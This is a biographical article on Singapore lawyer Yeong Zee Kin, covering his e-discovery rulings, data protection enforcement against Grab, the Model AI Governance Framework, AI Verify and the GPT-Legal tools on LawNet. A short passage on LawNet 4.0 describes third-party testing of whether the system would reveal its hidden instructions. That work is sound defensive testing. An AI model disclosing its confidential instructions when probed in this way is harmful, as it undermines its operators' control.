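# Yeong Zee Kin: his career in Singapore's courts, data protection regulator and Academy of Law

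## Technology lawyer and court registrar, before 2017

Yeong Zee Kin is a Singaporean lawyer who specialises in technology law. He has been chief executive of the Singapore Academy of Law (SAL) since 1 April 2023. SAL is a self-funded statutory body, created in 1988, that trains Singapore's lawyers, publishes the country's law reports and proposes law reform. Yeong has also been a prosecutor, a law firm partner, a court registrar and a data protection regulator. As a regulator, he led the work on the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework), Singapore's voluntary guide for organisations that deploy AI. His best-documented work from before 2017 concerns electronic discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit exchange relevant electronic documents.

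| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Start unknown, to 2003 | Deputy Public Prosecutor and State Counsel | Attorney-General's Chambers (AGC), which prosecutes crimes and advises the government on law |
| 2003 to 2005 | Head of LawNet, on loan from the AGC | SAL, which runs LawNet as its online legal research service |
| Probably between 2005 and 2009 | Partner | Rajah & Tann, a Singapore commercial law firm |
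| By August 2009, to at least spring 2014 | Senior Assistant Registrar, also Chief Information Officer | Supreme Court of Singapore, which consists of the High Court and the Court of Appeal |
| After spring 2014, to 2016 or 2017 | Senior State Counsel and Director of Technology Law | Civil Division of the AGC, which handles the government's non-criminal legal work |
| From some point between October 2016 and spring 2017, to March 2023 | Assistant Chief Executive of IMDA and Deputy Commissioner of the PDPC | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that regulates and promotes the technology and media industries; Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the regulator that enforces the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), Singapore's 2012 law on how private organisations collect, use and disclose personal data |
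| Since 1 April 2023 | Chief executive | SAL |

Several of these dates are approximate. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Yeong Zee Kin Appointed SAL Chief Executive* lists his posts in order but gives years only for LawNet and his return to SAL. Singapore Management University's speaker profile, *Yeong Zee Kin*, describes the work in more detail but gives no years. Yeong was already deciding a case as Senior Assistant Registrar on 27 August 2009, in *Fermin Aldabe v Standard Chartered Bank* (Yeong, 2009), and *Roundtable Tackles Discovery Issues in Singapore and US* (Atchley, 2014) gives him the same title in the spring of 2014. He was a partner at Rajah & Tann between his work as a prosecutor and his time at the court, so the partnership most likely began after his LawNet secondment ended in 2005.

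There is no known dated notice of his appointment at IMDA or the PDPC. IMDA's *Data Innovation & Protection* shows that the PDPC sits within the group he headed, so the two jobs went together. IMDA was formed on 1 October 2016, according to the International Institute of Communications, so he cannot have joined it earlier. OpenGov Asia (2017) interviewed him as Deputy Commissioner in the spring of that year, and an undated letter he signed under the same title cites enforcement figures for 2016. Denise Wong became Deputy Commissioner on 1 July 2023, three months after he moved to SAL, according to PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026).

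Yeong has received three state medals, according to the Singapore Academy of Law (2025). He received the Public Administration Medal (Silver) in 2014 for his work for the Supreme Court. He received the Public Service Medal in 2017 and the Public Service Medal (COVID-19) in 2022 for contributions to the Academy, whose Senate he joined in 2017.

### Prosecutor, LawNet and private practice

Yeong earned his first law degree at the National University of Singapore. He completed a master's degree in computer and communications law in 2000, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Yeong Zee Kin (Zeek)*. At the Attorney-General's Chambers, he prosecuted white-collar crime and cybercrime.

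In 2003 the AGC lent him to SAL to head the LawNet Secretariat, the staff who ran the service. LawNet was partway through an overhaul, and in October 2003 it released a new research system, Legal Prospector 2, with twelve added databases that included law firms' bulletins, practitioners' textbooks and decisions of the Copyright Tribunals. The Secretariat also worked with the Supreme Court and the technology company CrimsonLogic to carry out the recommendations of a review of the courts' electronic filing system. Its training centre taught 389 people in 46 classes over the year. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Annual Report 2003-2004* (2004), the source of these details, attributes the work to committees and the Secretariat, so it is hard to tell how much was Yeong's own. The chairman of the LawNet Management Committee was Lee Seiu Kin, then Second Solicitor-General, who later, as a High Court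 judge, heard an appeal from Yeong's most detailed decision on electronic discovery.

After LawNet, he went into private practice. He was a partner at Rajah & Tann, in the group that handled intellectual property, technology, entertainment and communications.

### The registrar and the problem of electronic documents

A registrar of Singapore's Supreme Court is a judicial officer who decides disputes that arise before trial, such as which documents one side must give the other. A party who disagrees can appeal to a High Court judge. Yeong managed the court's lists of shipping, intellectual property, information technology and employment cases. At various times he also ran its registry and statistics unit. Singapore Management University credits him with developing the court's special procedures for electronic discovery and for intellectual property cases.

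In *Sanae Achar v Sci-Gen Ltd*, Lee (2011) explained that discovery requires each party to disclose the relevant documents that it has, or once had, in its possession, custody or power. These include documents that damage its own case and documents that might lead the other side to further evidence. But the court orders discovery only where it is necessary for disposing fairly of the case or for saving costs. Lee was upholding an assistant registrar's order, and does not name the assistant registrar. Traditionally, a party listed its documents one by one and swore an affidavit that the list was complete. The other side then inspected the documents and took copies.

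This worked well when a company kept one paper file on each transaction. Yeong (2012), in *Breezeway Overseas Ltd v UBS AG*, described how e-mail had changed that practice. Employees created many duplicates by copying messages and attachments to colleagues. Each employee kept a separate mailbox, and few organisations still maintained a complete central file. Instead of pulling out one file, a company now had to search the accounts and computers of everyone involved, some of whom had left. Electronic files also carry metadata, hidden information such as the author and the date of a change, which is lost when someone prints the document.

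The Supreme Court responded on 30 July 2009 with Practice Direction No 3, a set of procedural instructions to litigants. It explained how to apply the law of discovery to electronic documents, without changing that law. Parties were to exchange searchable files in their original format, with the metadata intact. In deciding what to order, the court would consider the number of documents, the complexity of the case, the value of the claim, the parties' finances, the expense of retrieval and how significant the documents found were likely to be.

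Yeong applied these instructions four weeks later in *Fermin Aldabe*. A litigant without a lawyer wanted to inspect 14 e-mails and their header information on a bank's servers. Yeong reasoned that when a person cannot examine a document by eye alone, the party disclosing it must supply the technical means to do so. He allowed the litigant to view each message on a screen, called up by an operator, but not to access the bank's mailboxes. The bank could first check the metadata for grounds to object.

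Unusually, litigants could choose whether to use the practice direction. Lawyers whom the court consulted on a draft had asked for a gradual start. Yeong (2010), in *Deutsche Bank AG v Chang Tse Wen and others*, had to consider how this opt-in scheme worked and whether to order an electronic discovery protocol at all. He returned to the scheme in a 2012 paper, "Electronic Discovery: An Evolution of Law and Practice", written with Serena Lim of the legal technology companies Bizibody Technology and Litigation Edge. It appeared in a conference volume that he edited with Lee. Yeong (2014), in *Electronic discovery in Singapore*, cites the paper for the observation that the opt-in rule led to disputes over how parties were supposed to opt in. By then he thought the rule had been unnecessary.

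The court dropped the opt-in scheme on 1 March 2012. Under the revised version, parties had to consider electronic discovery if the dispute was worth more than S$1 million, the documents ran to more than 2,000 pages, or most of them were electronic. Lawyers were to work through a checklist with their clients, exchange the results and try to agree on a plan. The Singapore State Courts' *Discovery and Inspection of Electronically Stored Documents* kept an opt-in scheme for the lower courts.

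### Breezeway v UBS

Yeong published his reasons in *Breezeway* on 28 February 2012, two days before the revision. Breezeway, a family investment company with accounts at the Swiss bank UBS, borrowed from the bank in 2008 to buy bonds. It claimed that the bank's staff had described the loans as fixed until maturity and had not told it that it had to put up collateral. In March 2009 the bank demanded large sums at short notice (margin calls) and threatened to sell Breezeway's assets if it did not pay. Breezeway sued for misrepresentation, breach of contract and other wrongs, and asked for electronic discovery. Two of the employees who had handled the account had left the bank, which did not know how they had organised their documents.

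The 2009 practice direction had mentioned giving discovery in stages without explaining how, and Yeong set out a procedure. The parties identify the issues in dispute and the key witnesses, whom he called custodians because they hold both the knowledge and the documents. They then list where each custodian keeps files and decide which places to search. If the custodian has kept tidy folders, the party can hand over a copy of the relevant ones. Otherwise it runs a keyword search over agreed folders and an agreed period. Discovery extends to further custodians only if the first stage proves inadequate.

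He named six custodians at UBS, and the bank had to search their mailboxes, instant messages and personal folders on its network. Four were relevant to the period from February to August 2008, when Breezeway bought the bonds, and all six to the period around the margin calls, from February to June 2009. He did not require the bank to restore old backup tapes, since none of the issues justified it.

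The parties then had to agree on search terms, and Breezeway proposed 30. UBS accepted seven, which were names, account numbers and an e-mail address, and objected to the other 23 as too general for searching bankers' mailboxes. Yeong had told the parties to run the disputed terms first and count the hits, so he could see roughly how much each would return. He allowed ten of them and refused 13.

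His method was to start with the most specific terms and widen the search only as needed. The first terms were reference numbers, project names, witnesses' e-mail addresses, and notable events and places. Place names needed care. A search for "Suntec meeting" found nothing, but "Suntec" alone would have found far too much, because the bank's office was in Suntec City and its staff's e-mails ended with the address. Product names and phrases peculiar to the dispute came next. Everyday words were usually poor search terms, and so were legal terms such as "breach of contract", which the people writing the e-mails might never have used.

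| Terms he allowed | Reason | Where the bank had to search |
|---|---|---|
| "Kuznetski", "Bank of Moscow", "Kaupthing", "Republic of Venezuela" | Disputed bonds fairly particular to this customer | All the chosen locations |
| "ICICI", "VTB" | Disputed bonds that the bank's India desk also traded heavily | E-mail of the two former employees |
| "collateral" | Whether the loans had security, and which assets provided it | E-mail of the two former employees |
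| "fixed loan"; "fixed" within ten words of "maturity" | What the bank had said about the loans | All the chosen locations |
| "protest" | Breezeway's objections to the margin call and to the lower value the bank put on its bonds | All the chosen locations |

Yeong based these decisions on proportionality, meaning that the effort of discovery should match the amount at stake and the importance of the issue. He gave no figure for the claim or the cost of the search, but relied on the number of preliminary hits and how closely a term matched a disputed fact. "Protest" is a common word, but he allowed it everywhere because it related to a central issue and produced few hits. He was wary of litigants who used broad searches in the hope of finding a smoking gun, which he compared to "the emptying out of the adversary's filing cabinets".

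He also simplified the handover. After checking for privileged documents and other customers' secrets, the bank was to copy the results in their original format onto an optical disc that nobody could alter afterwards. The disc would count as a single item in the list of documents, so the parties would not have to list every e-mail.

UBS appealed against nine of the ten terms. It did not appeal against the search for "fixed" near "maturity", which its software could not perform. Lee (2012), in *Breezeway Overseas Ltd and another v UBS AG and others*, upheld eight of the nine without change. He limited the ninth, "protest", to the period from February to June 2009, because Breezeway accepted that it had made no protest before February.

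The more important part of the appeal concerned what happened after the search. Yeong had treated the results as relevant without requiring further review, and UBS feared that it would have to hand over irrelevant material. Lee held that a party may review the results for relevance but does not have to. If it does, a lawyer who knows the case must read each document before the party withholds it, and the party will generally bear the cost of that review even if it wins. Yeong had suggested using search terms to pick out privileged and confidential documents, but Lee applied the same conditions to these, so a person still had to read them. The ruling met the bank's objection but kept the incentive to rely on the search.

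In *Global Yellow Pages v Promedia Directories* in 2013, the High Court followed both *Breezeway* decisions and quoted Yeong on choosing keywords. A Hong Kong court cited him the next year on the cost of discovery. Singapore has since replaced the rules he applied, and the Rules of Court 2021 now govern discovery there (Allen & Gledhill, 2025).

In a review of five years of the practice direction, Yeong reported that a first stage usually involved six to eight custodians and that parties in almost all cases had managed without a second. He was describing his own court's experience and gave no count of cases. In one pending dispute, over a failed joint venture, the parties had 30 terabytes of data and 660 boxes of paper. They also worked in stages, but the searches were still expensive.

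The same article touches on data protection. In the Singapore case, a former employee wanted chat messages that his old employer had archived in a European country, and the employer argued that disclosing them would expose it to criminal penalties there. Yeong drew on English decisions that allow a court to order disclosure despite such a risk, though the court should weigh how likely prosecution is. He suggested that drafting the request carefully could reduce the conflict. The parties had put off a ruling by leaving the messages to a later stage.

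### Government adviser on technology law

At some point after the spring of 2014, Yeong returned to the AGC as Senior State Counsel and Director of Technology Law in its Civil Division. He was legal adviser to the Smart Nation Programme Office, which coordinated the government's digital projects, and to the Cyber Security Agency, which oversees the country's cyber defences. At the same time, he was senior director for legal special projects at the Ministry of Communications and Information. Much less is known about this work than about his court decisions, because governments rarely publish the legal advice they receive, and SAL and Singapore Management University give only his titles and the offices he advised.

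## Data protection regulator and author of AI guidance, to March 2023

From about 2017, Yeong held two posts at once. As Deputy Commissioner of the PDPC, he managed data protection policy and issued orders against organisations that broke the PDPA. As Assistant Chief Executive of IMDA, he was responsible for promoting AI and data analytics in industry and building a supply of AI talent, according to Development Asia's *Zee Kin Yeong*. The PDPA designates IMDA as the PDPC.

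Yeong therefore both policed companies' use of personal data and encouraged them to do more with it. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore*, an early talk probably from before January 2019, he described the task as balancing technological innovation against consumers' concerns through "enabling regulations". His enforcement decisions give some idea of how he struck that balance.

### A decision against Grab

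Yeong (2020) ruled in *Grabcar Pte Ltd* on a fault in the app of Grab, a Singapore ride-hailing, food delivery and digital payments company. Its GrabHitch service matched passengers with drivers who were already going their way. When a driver opened their profile, the app requested it from a web address that contained the driver's user ID. Grab realised that someone might change the ID and see another driver's data, though it found no evidence that anyone had. On 30 August 2019 it released an update that removed the ID from the address, so the address was the same for every driver.

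The update caused a new problem. To reduce the load on its database, the app cached the data it fetched from each address and reused it for 10 seconds. This was safe while each driver had a separate address. Once all drivers shared one, the app sent the same person's data to every driver for 10 seconds, then fetched new data and repeated the error.

Grab withdrew the update within about 40 minutes and notified the PDPC that day. It first counted 5,651 affected drivers, but later said that up to 21,541 drivers and passengers were affected. The data at risk included profile pictures, passengers' names, number plates, wallet balances, and the addresses and times of trips. To prevent unauthorised transfers, Grab raised the minimum withdrawal from a GrabHitch wallet to S$200,000.

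Section 24 of the PDPA requires an organisation to make reasonable security arrangements for the personal data it holds. Yeong found that Grab had changed the address without assessing whether requests would still reach the right account, even though the user ID had served that purpose. He also found that Grab had tested the update inadequately. Tests before a release have to imitate real use, but Grab admitted that it had not simulated several users opening the app, either at once or one after another. It also had not tested the update with the cache. These poor procedures breached the Act, which requires reasonable precautions, not bug-free software.

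Yeong gave Grab credit for cooperating, but this was its fourth breach of section 24 and the second to involve a similar mistake. He called the repeated breaches "a significant cause for concern" and imposed a penalty of S$10,000, which was 1% of the S$1 million maximum at the time. He did not explain how he had arrived at the amount. He also gave the company 120 days to adopt a policy of data protection by design for its mobile apps, which meant considering privacy from the start of development.

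He also edited that year's volume of PDPC's *Personal Data Protection Digest* (2020), to which various authors contributed articles.

### The 2020 amendments to the PDPA

Parliament raised the maximum penalty a few months later, in the first comprehensive revision of the PDPA. According to his DealStreetAsia speaker biography, Yeong oversaw the review and amendments between 2018 and 2020. The Singapore Academy of Law, in its own biography, also credits him with overseeing the development of the Act itself, but this is doubtful because the Act dates from 2012, when he was a court registrar.

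The original Act relied heavily on consent. A company told people why it wanted their data and asked them to agree. In GovInsider's *Inside Singapore's vision for data and privacy*, an interview from about early 2020, Yeong said this was becoming harder because companies could not always foresee how they would use data later. Those that trained machine learning models on large datasets would struggle to obtain consent from everyone in them, and a sensor in a public place often has no screen for requesting it. Asking for consent might not even be desirable when detecting fraud or money laundering. He wanted companies to assess the risks of a new use of data and reduce them in advance, instead of checking boxes. Where the law still required consent, he favoured asking at the moment of use, for example with a pop-up just before a company shared someone's data.

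Singapore's *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2020* followed much of this reasoning. Most of the Act took effect on 1 February 2021. Under deemed consent by notification, a company must first assess whether its plan is likely to harm the people concerned, and take steps to prevent or reduce any harm. It then tells them about the plan and gives them a reasonable period to object. If they do not respond, the law treats them as having consented.

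*Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Act Shifts Away From a Consent-Centric Framework* (Hopland, Dorwart and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2020) describes two further exceptions that let companies handle personal data without consent. A company may rely on legitimate interests if these outweigh any adverse effect on the individual. It may also use personal data to improve its products or understand its customers, if it could not reasonably do so with data that does not identify anyone and a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. In a 2021 talk, *Regulators’ Perspectives on AI, Technology and Personal Data Protection*, Yeong presented both exceptions as ways to make it easier to use data for innovation, including AI. His example of a legitimate interest was monitoring payments for signs of fraud.

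In return, companies must now notify the PDPC within three days of concluding that a data breach is likely to cause significant harm or is large in scale, which Rödl & Partner's *Singapore PDPA amendments enter into force* puts at 500 or more people. Grab's fault would have easily passed that threshold. The maximum penalty rose to 10% of annual turnover in Singapore for companies with turnover above S$10 million there. Individuals who knowingly or recklessly disclose or misuse personal data, or re-identify people in anonymised data, face a fine of up to S$5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The amendments also created a right to have one company send a person's data directly to another, but the published Act gives no starting date for that right.

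Blockchains, shared records whose entries nobody can delete, were difficult to fit into the PDPA. The Act requires organisations to stop keeping personal data they no longer need, or to remove whatever links it to individuals. In his early talk, Yeong asked whether destroying the encryption keys would be enough, since the entry would remain but nobody could read it. He also asked whether an organisation could correct an entry by adding a note pointing to a newer one, and he left both questions open.

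His two jobs overlapped in a scheme for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations learn from data without revealing it. Some phone keyboards, for instance, learn to predict the next word by training on each user's device and sending back only adjustments to the model. IMDA offered to pay up to half of a company's costs for trying out such a technology, while the PDPC advised the company on how to comply with the PDPA. Yeong described the scheme in a 2022 talk, *Singapore's Approach to Building Trustworthy AI*.

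### The Model Framework

The PDPA applies to AI only when it involves personal data. The Model Framework covers AI more generally, but has no legal force. The PDPC released the first edition at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019 and the second a year later. The framework won a 2019 WSIS Prize from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The Singapore Academy of Law credits Yeong with leading the work, while IAPP's *Personal Data Protection Commission announces new leader* credits Tan Kiat How, the Commissioner at the time. Yeong was Tan's deputy, so he most likely led the work under Tan's direction.

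PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is the second edition. It is meant for organisations that deploy AI at scale, and not for those that merely update office software that now includes some AI. It has two guiding principles:

- When organisations use AI to make decisions, the process should be explainable, transparent and fair. The PDPC accepts that no organisation can achieve this perfectly.
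- AI should be human-centric, meaning that people's interests, including their well-being and safety, come first in its design and use.

The guidance covers four areas. The first is internal governance, including who is responsible for AI in an organisation and how the organisation manages the risks. At Mastercard, for example, a council reviews high-risk AI projects, while low-risk ones go ahead without review. The second area is the degree of human involvement in decisions. The third is operations management, which concerns the data and the models. The fourth is communication with customers and others the AI affects.

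Much of the technical advice falls under operations management. Companies should know where their data came from and check it for bias. One example is pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants. It applies a rule from American employment practice that the selection rate for any protected group must be at least 80% of the majority group's rate. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the model selects 50 men, it must select at least 40 women.

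Companies should also be able to explain their models' decisions, but the PDPC warns that technical details may not help an ordinary person. It may be more useful to tell a rejected applicant that they would have succeeded if their average debt had been 15% lower. If a company cannot explain a model, it can at least document that the model gives consistent results when the facts are the same. Companies may also keep some algorithms secret, such as those that detect fraud, because criminals could use the details to avoid being caught.

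To decide how far people should be involved, an organisation chooses between three arrangements:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** the AI makes recommendations and a person decides. A doctor might use AI to suggest diagnoses, but choose the final one.
- **Human-over-the-loop:** the AI operates while a person supervises and can take over. A driver using satellite navigation can change the route during the trip.
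- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the AI decides, and nobody can override it. An online shop might recommend products this way.

The choice depends mainly on how likely the AI's decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. The PDPC sets these out in a two-by-two matrix, with high and low values for each, but does not prescribe an arrangement for every box. Organisations may also consider other factors, such as whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, and whether human review is practical. A person should be able to take control of a safety-critical system, or the system should be able to shut down safely.

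The PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants AI to recommend food products based on customers' browsing and past purchases. It defines harm as recommending something the customer does not want. The probability of harm may be high or low, depending on how well the system works, but the severity is low because customers decide for themselves whether to buy. The shop can therefore let the AI make recommendations without human oversight, though it should review that choice regularly.

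This result depends heavily on the definition of harm. If the shop also considered how repeatedly recommending sweets affects someone's health, it might judge the severity differently. The shop makes that judgement itself and needs no outside approval.

The same document uses Grab as a real example. Grab's AI matched drivers with passengers more than 5,000 times a minute, far too often for people to check each match, and a poor match rarely endangered anyone. Grab therefore let the AI make matches without human review and monitored the model's performance. The PDPC published this in January 2020, after Grab had reported its caching fault but before Yeong ruled on it. The example concerns a different part of Grab's business, but it shows how closely the regulator worked with companies that it might have to penalise.

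### AI Verify

Customers had little way to check a company's claim that it followed the Model Framework. The PDPC and IMDA had already produced a self-assessment guide with the World Economic Forum, and in 2022 they introduced AI Verify, a software toolkit that companies could use to test their own AI systems.

AI Verify combined technical tests, which examine how a model behaves, with process checks, for which the company supplies evidence of how it built and managed the system. Yeong set out the scope in his 2022 talk:

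| Principle | Technical test | Evidence for the process check |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | None | The company tells affected people about the system's intended use, limits and risks |
| Explainability | Which factors contribute to the model's output | The company considered explainability when it chose the model |
| Repeatability and reproducibility | None | Records of where the model and data came from |
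| Safety | None | The company assessed the risks, reduced known ones and judged whether the rest were acceptable |
| Robustness | Whether the model works as expected when it receives unexpected input | The company reviewed what might impair performance, including deliberate attacks |
| Fairness | Whether sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, bias the output when compared with the correct answers | The company had a strategy for choosing its measure of fairness, and defined sensitive attributes in line with the law and its own values |
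| Accountability | None | Managers properly oversaw the system's development and use |
| Human agency and oversight | None | The design lets people make decisions or take control |

AI Verify had technical tests for only three of the eight principles and relied on the company's own documents for the others. Yeong had presented 12 principles a year earlier, when the testing framework was new. The shorter list no longer had separate entries for security, data governance, and the wider benefit to society and the environment.

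As Yeong said, AI Verify did not set ethical standards. It could confirm that a system performed as its owner claimed, but the owner chose which attributes to treat as sensitive in the fairness test. A good result therefore did not mean a regulator had found the system fair. Yeong said IMDA was working towards testing by independent third parties.

### Why he preferred voluntary guidance

In the same talk, Yeong named three concerns that consumers had about AI. It might discriminate against people in decisions that affected their lives or livelihoods. It might cause harm because it malfunctioned or someone used it improperly. And people might have no way to have a decision reviewed or to obtain compensation. In an interview with the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) in about 2020, he had raised the broader concern that AI operating without defined limits might make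 decisions contrary to a society's moral and policy standards.

He nevertheless thought it too early for a general AI law. He told KAS that industry had not worked with AI long enough to establish best practices, so governance had to be "voluntary and light-touch for now". Regulating too early would raise compliance costs and discourage companies from trying new uses. He also wanted lawyers to work out how existing law, such as product liability, applied to AI before Parliament wrote new rules. IMDA and its partners had set up a research centre at Singapore Management University partly for this purpose.

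Yeong accepted binding rules in some cases. He argued that regulation should address the effects of AI in a particular sector, because the same technology can be harmless in one sector and dangerous in another. A model that recognises objects poses little risk when it helps a shopper find merchandise. In a driverless car, the same model has to recognise people in the road, and regulators would need to set standards for the whole system, including its brakes. Singapore had already changed its road traffic law to allow trials of driverless cars.

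This is a reasonable argument against detailed rules for a new technology, but companies can ignore voluntary guidance. Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) noted that the Model Framework is not legally binding. The framework does especially little about recourse, one of Yeong's three concerns, because it does not address legal liability and gives an injured person no right to compensation. A legal guide on Mondaq suggests that judges could still refer to it when deciding how much care a company should have taken, though case law has not settled the point.

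There is some evidence that companies used the guidance. DBS Bank considered the matrix when it introduced an AI model to detect money laundering, and chose to keep a human over the loop, Computer Weekly reported. More than 60 companies had given input and feedback on the guidance by 2021, and more than 40 had expressed interest in the AI Verify pilot by the time of Yeong's 2022 talk. Nearly 500 professionals had taken a related certification course in AI ethics by August 2024, according to Yeong (2024), in *Singapore’s twin-engine approach to AI regulation*. But these companies and professionals volunteered, and the figures do not show how many of the businesses that use AI in Singapore follow the guidance or whether it prevented harm.

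The threat of penalties did not stop Grab from breaking section 24 of the PDPA four times. But Yeong could order the company to pay a penalty and change its procedures, which he could not have done under the Model Framework.

### International work

Yeong was a member of the expert group that developed the 2019 AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets economic policy standards. The G20 group of major economies endorsed the principles that year. The expert group worked collectively, so his own contribution is unclear. He later joined the OECD's Network of Experts on AI and an informal group that advised on its privacy guidelines. He was also an observer on the European Commission's expert group on AI and an expert in the data governance working group of the Global Partnership on AI.

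He told KAS that countries would probably converge on principles such as fairness and explainability but apply them differently. How much a company has to explain, for example, would depend on what people in each society expect. He saw the Model Framework as Singapore's attempt to turn shared principles into practices a company could demonstrate.

### His successor

Denise Wong took over both of Yeong's posts. A decision dated 8 June 2023, two months after he moved to SAL, still names him as Deputy Commissioner. The decision, in choco-up's archive *pdpc_decisions*, concerns a repair business that had published a customer's address and phone number in reply to a one-star review.

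According to the PDPC, Wong became Commissioner on 1 April 2026 and kept the IMDA post, so one person still holds both jobs. Yeong had spoken of balancing innovation against consumers' concerns. *Singapore's AI ambitions are reshaping role of its privacy regulator* (Galvez, 2026) quotes Wong as saying, "I don't really see it as needing to balance". Galvez noted that other governments might still prefer AI legislation or stronger enforcement.

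IMDA extended the Model Framework to generative AI in 2024, and the framework remains voluntary in 2026. In July 2026 the government added voluntary transparency guidelines, and the PDPC issued guidelines requiring companies to tell consumers when they use personal data to train generative AI, as Techgoondu's *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* (2026) reported.

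## Chief executive of the Singapore Academy of Law, from April 2023

On 13 February 2023, SAL announced that Yeong would become its chief executive on 1 April. He had headed SAL's LawNet Secretariat two decades earlier, and according to Singapore Academy of Law (2023) he had since sat on the committees for LawNet, IT security and TechLaw.Fest, an annual conference on law and technology. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, who is also SAL's president, said Yeong had "never really left". Some conference biographies from after April 2023 are out of date and still place him at IMDA.

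In a 2023 interview with Asian Legal Business, Yeong divided SAL's work into three parts: professional development, the development of Singapore law, and trust services. Trust services are tasks in which the public relies on SAL to keep or certify something. LegalTechTalk's *Singapore Academy of Law* lists a registry of wills, stakeholding (holding money during property sales), and appointing notaries and commissioners for oaths. SAL's statutory functions also include appointing Senior Counsel, a title for exceptional advocates.

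SAL also authenticates Singapore documents for use abroad. In June 2025 it began issuing some authentication certificates electronically, through a system it developed with IMDA, so foreign authorities can check them online immediately. *Guided by Principle, Defined by Purpose*, SAL's annual report for 2024/2025, describes the system and puts SAL's membership at 14,918, including judges, practising lawyers, in-house lawyers and academics.

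Yeong manages SAL day to day, while a Senate under the Chief Justice sets its strategy. Judges chair many of the committees, and LawNet belongs to a subsidiary with its own chief executive, Kenta Kusano, as Singapore Academy of Law's *Senate* shows. This makes it hard to tell which of SAL's projects since 2023 were Yeong's own ideas.

### AI summaries of judgments

Each judgment in the Singapore Law Reports has a summary with catchwords, the facts and the court's holdings, which helps lawyers looking for precedents decide which judgments to read. Judges' law clerks write these summaries, but only for the judgments that SAL's Council of Law Reporting selects. The rest, known as unreported judgments, had no summaries.

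In May 2024, Yeong signed an agreement with IMDA, his former employer, to develop GPT-Legal, a large language model for Singapore law. According to IMDA's *Legal research to become more efficient with new large language model* (2024), the model's first task was to summarise more than 15,000 judgments.

The partners further trained an open-source model on LawNet's data, according to GovInsider's *Singapore trials agentic AI for corporate compliance, launches GenAI search engine* (2025). Singapore Law Watch's *New AI service to help lawyers go through 15,000 judgments* reported that law clerks reviewed some of the model's output and the developers fed the reviewed copies back to it.

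LawNet introduced the summaries in September 2024. They covered about 15,000 judgments going back to 1965, in addition to some 10,000 that clerks had summarised, according to Practice Source's *New AI service to help lawyers go through 15,000 judgments*. On average, the model reduced a judgment of 8,000 words to a summary of 800.

Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound plausible, an error known as hallucination. LawNet gives users three ways to check a summary:

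- **Low-confidence paragraphs:** LawNet highlights a whole paragraph in yellow if the judgment may not support it well.
- **Unmatched entities:** It highlights a name or other term in pink if the term does not appear in the judgment.
- **Matching paragraphs:** The user can move between a paragraph of the summary and the corresponding passages of the judgment.

A pink highlight can be a false alarm, for example when the summary gives a person's initials and the judgment gives the full name. The check also looks only for terms that are missing from the judgment, so it would miss a summary that confused the buyer with the seller, because both names would still match. A lawyer would have to find that mistake by reading the judgment, unless the yellow highlighting revealed it.

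IMDA had also promised an accuracy score for each summary, to help lawyers judge how far to rely on it. LawNet's *Introducing*, the release notes for the 2025 version of the service, mentions no such score. Instead, LawNet leaves out any summary that falls below a threshold of "perceived factual accuracy". This removes the worst summaries but doesn't show lawyers how far a published one exceeded the threshold.

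### Question-and-answer search

SAL launched LawNet 4.0 on 11 September 2025. Its main new feature was a search that answers questions, using a later version of GPT-Legal. It works in four steps:

1. The user types a question in ordinary language, such as "What are the elements of fraudulent misrepresentation?"
2. The system identifies any case citations and names of legislation in the question.
3. Using these and the question's keywords, it looks for relevant passages in LawNet's Singapore cases and legislation. It compares meanings, so a passage need not use the same words as the question.
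4. The model writes an answer and lists the sources. Numbered footnotes link parts of the answer to the extracts behind them.

Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. A model without retrieval answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong, and the user cannot see where a statement came from. Retrieval gives the model the relevant text before it writes. The answer may still be wrong, because the search may miss an important case or the model may misread one. LawNet also warns that parts of an answer may have no source. The yellow and pink highlights appear only in the judgment summaries, so a lawyer checking an answer has to rely on the footnotes.

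This is a considerable change for lawyers used to keywords, who would previously have researched the same question by entering "fraudulent misrepresentation" AND "contract". As a registrar in *Breezeway*, Yeong had ruled on search terms of this kind one by one. LawNet 4.0 also keeps a keyword search, and ranks its results partly by legal authority. Decisions of higher courts come first, and a case moves up if later courts have followed it and none has since overruled it.

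The developers tuned the model for contract law, which underlies many specialised fields, and planned to add family and criminal law. Ong Chen Hui of IMDA said the system would decline questions outside its scope (Lee Li Ying, 2025, *AI-powered search engine to help Singapore lawyers with legal research*). According to LawNet's release notes, however, it will attempt any query. The notes are the better guide because they are SAL's own instructions to users. An answer to a question about divorce therefore doesn't show that the developers had tuned the model for family law.

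SAL had an outside company, Resaro, test the system in a programme led by IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation. Yeong had said in 2022 that IMDA was working towards independent testing of this kind. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes three sets of tests. The first checked whether answers were correct, complete and faithful to their sources. The second checked whether the system would reveal confidential material, such as the developers' hidden instructions to the model. In the third, Resaro repeated questions exactly, then varied them with typing errors, synonyms and changes of tone, to see whether the answers stayed consistent.

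Resaro found that general-purpose test questions worked poorly for law. A newer decision may supersede an older one, and a small change in the facts may change the correct answer, so each test question needs enough context to have a single right answer. Resaro also concluded that testers should assess citations and completeness as well as correctness. An accurate answer can still omit an exception that decides the case.

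Resaro's summary gives no accuracy scores. SAL's best-known figure for LawNet 4.0 is about speed, with response times up to ten times faster. About 10,000 people subscribe to LawNet, including more than three-quarters of Singapore's private lawyers, so even a low error rate could affect many cases.

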